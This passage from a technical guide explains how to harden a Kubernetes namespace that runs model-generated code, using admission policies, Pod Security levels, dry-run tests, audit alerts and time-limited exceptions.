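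Kubernetes also allows one memory limit for a whole pod. According to Linuxiac's *Kubernetes 1.38 Set to Improve Resource Management and Pod Evictions* (2026), pod-level limits are expected to become stable in v1.38. This policy rejects a pod that sets only the pod-level limit, which is safe but may surprise pod authors. An operator whose nodes all support the feature could check the pod-level limit instead of adding up the containers' memory limits. Each container would still need its own storage limits.

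Image names need a separate policy that also matches `UPDATE` on `pods`, because users can change the image of a running pod.

#### The binding

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: generated-code-pods
spec:
  policyName: generated-code-pods
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
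        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: generated-code
```

`policyName` must match the policy's name. `Deny` rejects the request and `Audit` records the violation. Kubernetes doesn't allow `Deny` and `Warn` together, since the denial error already contains the message. The selector uses the namespace's built-in name label, which teams can't change.

#### Checking the syntax

The API server rejects a policy with a syntax error, but a misspelled field produces only a warning under `status.typeChecking`. Operators should check for warnings there before relying on the policy, though a warning doesn't always mean the policy is wrong. For example, the checker may warn about a policy that joins the lists of ordinary and debugging containers, because their types differ, but the sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation does the same.

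The quantity functions require v1.29, according to Kubernetes, and ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has been stable since v1.30, so older examples may need changes. Kubernetes (2023) describes a library of policies from the security tool Kubescape, including one for the read-only root filesystem that the US National Security Agency recommends. The sample uses the `v1alpha1` API, so an operator should look for a current copy.

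### A pod that passes

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: script-1
  namespace: generated-code
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  enableServiceLinks: false
  restartPolicy: Never
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 60
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 1000
    runAsGroup: 1000
    supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict
    seccompProfile:
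      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: script
    image: registry.example/python-runner:1.4
    command: ["python3", "/input/script.py"]
    workingDir: /work
    env:
    - name: HOME
      value: /work
    securityContext:
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    resources:
      limits:
        cpu: "1"
        memory: 512Mi
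        ephemeral-storage: 1Gi
    volumeMounts:
    - name: input
      mountPath: /input
    - name: work
      mountPath: /work
    - name: tmp
      mountPath: /tmp
  volumes:
  - name: input
    configMap:
      name: script-1
  - name: work
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 512Mi
  - name: tmp
    emptyDir:
      medium: Memory
      sizeLimit: 64Mi
```

The service first stores the script and the customer's spreadsheet in a ConfigMap named `script-1`, which can hold up to 1 MiB. The container mounts it at `/input`. `restartPolicy: Never` stops the kubelet from running a failed script again, and `activeDeadlineSeconds` ends the pod after a minute. Neither policy requires those two settings, so the service's template has to include them.

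### Pods that fail

Each row changes the accepted pod. The API server runs Pod Security Admission before ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, so Restricted reports its violations first.

| Change | First check to reject it | Would Restricted alone admit it? |
|---|---|---|
| `privileged: true` | Schema validation | No, the pod never reaches it |
| `privileged: true` and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: true` | Restricted | No |
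| `hostPID: true` | Restricted | No |
| A `hostPath` volume | Restricted | No |
| `SYS_ADMIN` under `capabilities.add` | Restricted | No |
| A projected volume with a service-account token | `volumes` | Yes |
| No `runtimeClassName` | `runtime` | Yes |
| `runtimeClassName: gvisr` | The built-in RuntimeClass controller | No, the pod never reaches it |
| No `automountServiceAccountToken` | `token` | Yes |
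| An init container with a writable root filesystem but otherwise correct settings | `files` | Yes |
| `hostUsers: false`, `runAsUser: 0` and no `runAsNonRoot` | `user` | Yes |
| A memory limit of `"0"` | `limits` | Yes |

The first row is a common mistake in tests. A privileged container can't also forbid privilege escalation, so the API server rejects this pod as invalid. The rejection doesn't show whether any security rule works. The second row tests the Restricted rule.

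The Restricted profile alone would admit six of the twelve variants. The pod without a RuntimeClass is probably the most dangerous of them because it would run model-generated code directly on the node's kernel.

### Protecting the rest of the cluster

An attacker with a stolen credential may be able to create pods in other namespaces, so the whole cluster needs at least Baseline. A recent flaw, CVE-2026-2270, also let a user with certain rights in one namespace make the StatefulSet controller, which manages pods with stable names, create a pod in another. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026), the flaw was rated medium, and versions 1.34.12, 1.35.9, 1.36.5 and 1.37.1 fix it.

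#### A Baseline default

This file, based on a Kubernetes template, changes the default for namespaces without Pod Security labels. It has no exemptions, and the administrator passes it to the API server with `--admission-control-config-file`:

```yaml
kind: AdmissionConfiguration
apiVersion: apiserver.config.k8s.io/v1
plugins:
- name: PodSecurity
  configuration:
    kind: PodSecurityConfiguration
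    apiVersion: pod-security.admission.config.k8s.io/v1
    defaults:
      enforce: "baseline"
      enforce-version: "v1.37"
      audit: "restricted"
      audit-version: "latest"
      warn: "restricted"
      warn-version: "latest"
```

Talos, a Linux distribution built for Kubernetes, ships with the same three levels. Talos' *Pod Security* also exempts `kube-system`, the namespace for Kubernetes' own components. Setting that namespace's `enforce` label to `privileged` is better because an exemption would also turn off the audit record. Administrators should label `kube-system` and the node agents' namespace before changing the default. Otherwise, the API server may reject the replacement pod for a failed network plugin.

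#### A rule on namespace labels

A default doesn't stop someone from setting a weaker label. This policy allows the Privileged level only in two named namespaces:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: pod-security-labels
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
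      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["namespaces"]
  variables:
  - name: labels
    expression: "has(object.metadata.labels) ? object.metadata.labels : {}"
  - name: level
    expression: >-
      'pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce' in variables.labels ?
      variables.labels['pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce'] :
      'baseline'
  - name: version
    expression: >-
      'pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version' in variables.labels ?
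      variables.labels['pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version'] :
      'v1.37'
  validations:
  - message: "Only listed namespaces may use Privileged"
    expression: >-
      variables.level in ['baseline', 'restricted'] ||
      object.metadata.name in ['kube-system', 'node-agents']
  - message: "generated-code must use Restricted"
    expression: >-
      object.metadata.name != 'generated-code' ||
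      variables.level == 'restricted'
  - message: "Use a current policy version"
    expression: "variables.version in ['v1.37', 'latest']"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: pod-security-labels
spec:
  policyName: pod-security-labels
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

The binding has no selector, so it covers every namespace. The version rule matters because pinning Restricted to an old version can weaken it without changing its name. According to Kubernetes, Restricted has required a seccomp profile only since v1.19 and has required containers to drop capabilities only since v1.22, so a namespace pinned to v1.18 enforces neither requirement.

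Customers of managed services usually can't change the API server's default. They can instead replace `'baseline'` in the `level` variable with `'privileged'`, so that the policy rejects any new namespace without an explicit label.

#### Node agents

In `node-agents`, a further policy can accept new pods only from the controller that runs DaemonSets:

```
request.userInfo.username ==
  'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:daemon-set-controller'
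```

This expression would also reject a pod created there through CVE-2026-2270, because the request would come from the StatefulSet controller. The account name is correct if each built-in controller has its own account, as is usual. The audit log shows the actual name. `kube-system` needs a longer list because other controllers and the kubelets also create pod objects there.

#### Who can change the rules

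Only cluster administrators and the automation that deploys policies should be able to change namespaces, admission policies, bindings, webhook configurations, RuntimeClasses, or any DaemonSet in `node-agents`. The spreadsheet service needs only to create, read and delete pods and ConfigMaps in `generated-code` and to read the pods' logs.

Loading policies from files on the API server also protects them from someone with a stolen administrator credential. You can move all the policies above to files because they don't use parameter objects. Their names, their bindings' names and each `policyName` must then end in `.static.k8s.io`.

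Another option is to keep the policies in the API and use a file-based rule to block changes to them. The sample rule in the Kubernetes documentation protects six types of admission object. The version in the Kubernetes announcement covers four of them, leaving out mutating policies and their bindings.

### Rollout

The first step is to find out which existing pods would fail. Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* gives this command, which tests every namespace against Baseline without changing any labels:

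```
kubectl label --dry-run=server --overwrite ns --all \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=baseline
```

The administrator can then set `audit` and `warn` in every namespace, fix the violations and add `enforce` one namespace at a time. This command lists the namespaces that don't have an `enforce` label yet:

```
kubectl get namespaces --selector='!pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce'
```

The custom policies should start with a trial that uses `validationActions: [Warn, Audit]`. During the trial, expressions that cause errors produce warnings and audit entries, even with `failurePolicy: Fail`, so the trial also finds mistakes in the policy. If a Job creates the pods, the warnings go to the Job controller, where nobody reads them, so the audit log is the better record. The trial should last long enough to include infrequent tasks, such as a monthly report.

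Once the violations stop, the administrator changes the actions to `[Deny, Audit]`. A new `generated-code` namespace doesn't need a trial, because it has no existing pods to break.

### Automated tests

The accepted pod and its failing variants belong in the same repository as the policy. This script sends each one to the API server as a dry run:

```sh
for f in accepted/*.yaml; do
  kubectl create --dry-run=server -f "$f" || exit 1
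done
for f in rejected/*.yaml; do
  want=$(sed -n '1s/^# //p' "$f")
  if out=$(kubectl create --dry-run=server -f "$f" 2>&1); then
    echo "$f was accepted"; exit 1
  fi
  echo "$out" | grep -qF -- "$want" ||
    { echo "$f: $out"; exit 1; }
done
```

The first line of each rejected file is a comment with the expected error, such as `# denied request: volumes:` or `# violates PodSecurity`. Each test compares the actual error with this comment. Otherwise, a test could pass because a typo in the pod or a missing permission caused the rejection.

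The tests should run after every policy change and Kubernetes upgrade, using an account with the same permissions as the spreadsheet service. The API server can take a few seconds to start using a new policy, so the script should wait before testing it. Testing the rules for debugging containers requires a running pod. Dry runs don't start containers, so the kernel-version check is still necessary to confirm that `gvisor` pods run under gVisor.

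### Alerts

The API server records changes to policies and namespaces if its audit configuration includes a rule like this one:

```yaml
- level: Request
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
  resources:
  - group: admissionregistration.k8s.io
  - group: ""
    resources: ["namespaces"]
```

The `Request` level includes the submitted content, so an alert can show which label or expression changed. Any change that didn't come from the deployment automation should page someone.

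Changes to policy files don't appear in the audit log because they don't go through the API. The metric `apiserver_manifest_admission_config_controller_last_config_info` includes a hash of each API server's files, and an alert can compare that hash with the expected value.

According to Kubernetes, `pod_security_exemptions_total` counts exempt requests. It should stay at zero with the configuration above, so any increase suggests someone has added an exemption.

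### Exceptions that expire

A sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation skips its image check for any Deployment labelled `exempt: "true"`. That works for a naming convention but not for a security rule, because authors could add the label to exempt their own pods. Match conditions are also a poor place for exceptions. Red Hat's *Chapter 6. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy [admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1]* explains that the API server skips the whole policy if any match condition is false, so an exception meant for one rule would turn off every rule in the policy.

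It is safer to give each exception its own temporary namespace. Suppose a team needs privileged mode for three days to test a storage driver. An administrator adds `driver-test` to the list in the label policy and creates the namespace at the Privileged level. A separate policy for new pods in that namespace sets the end date:

```
timestamp(object.metadata.creationTimestamp) <
  timestamp('2026-12-11T00:00:00Z') &&
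has(object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds) &&
object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds <= 3600
```

CEL in Kubernetes has no function for the current time, but the expression can use the new pod's `creationTimestamp` instead. The API server sets that field before validating rules run and overwrites any value the author supplied. The operator should test the expression with a past date before relying on it.

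The deadline is necessary because admission doesn't stop pods that are already running. Users can shorten a pod's deadline but can't extend or remove it, so the last privileged pod ends within an hour of the exception's expiry. A scheduled task should then delete the namespace and remove its name from the label policy. If that task fails, the expiry date still prevents new pods.
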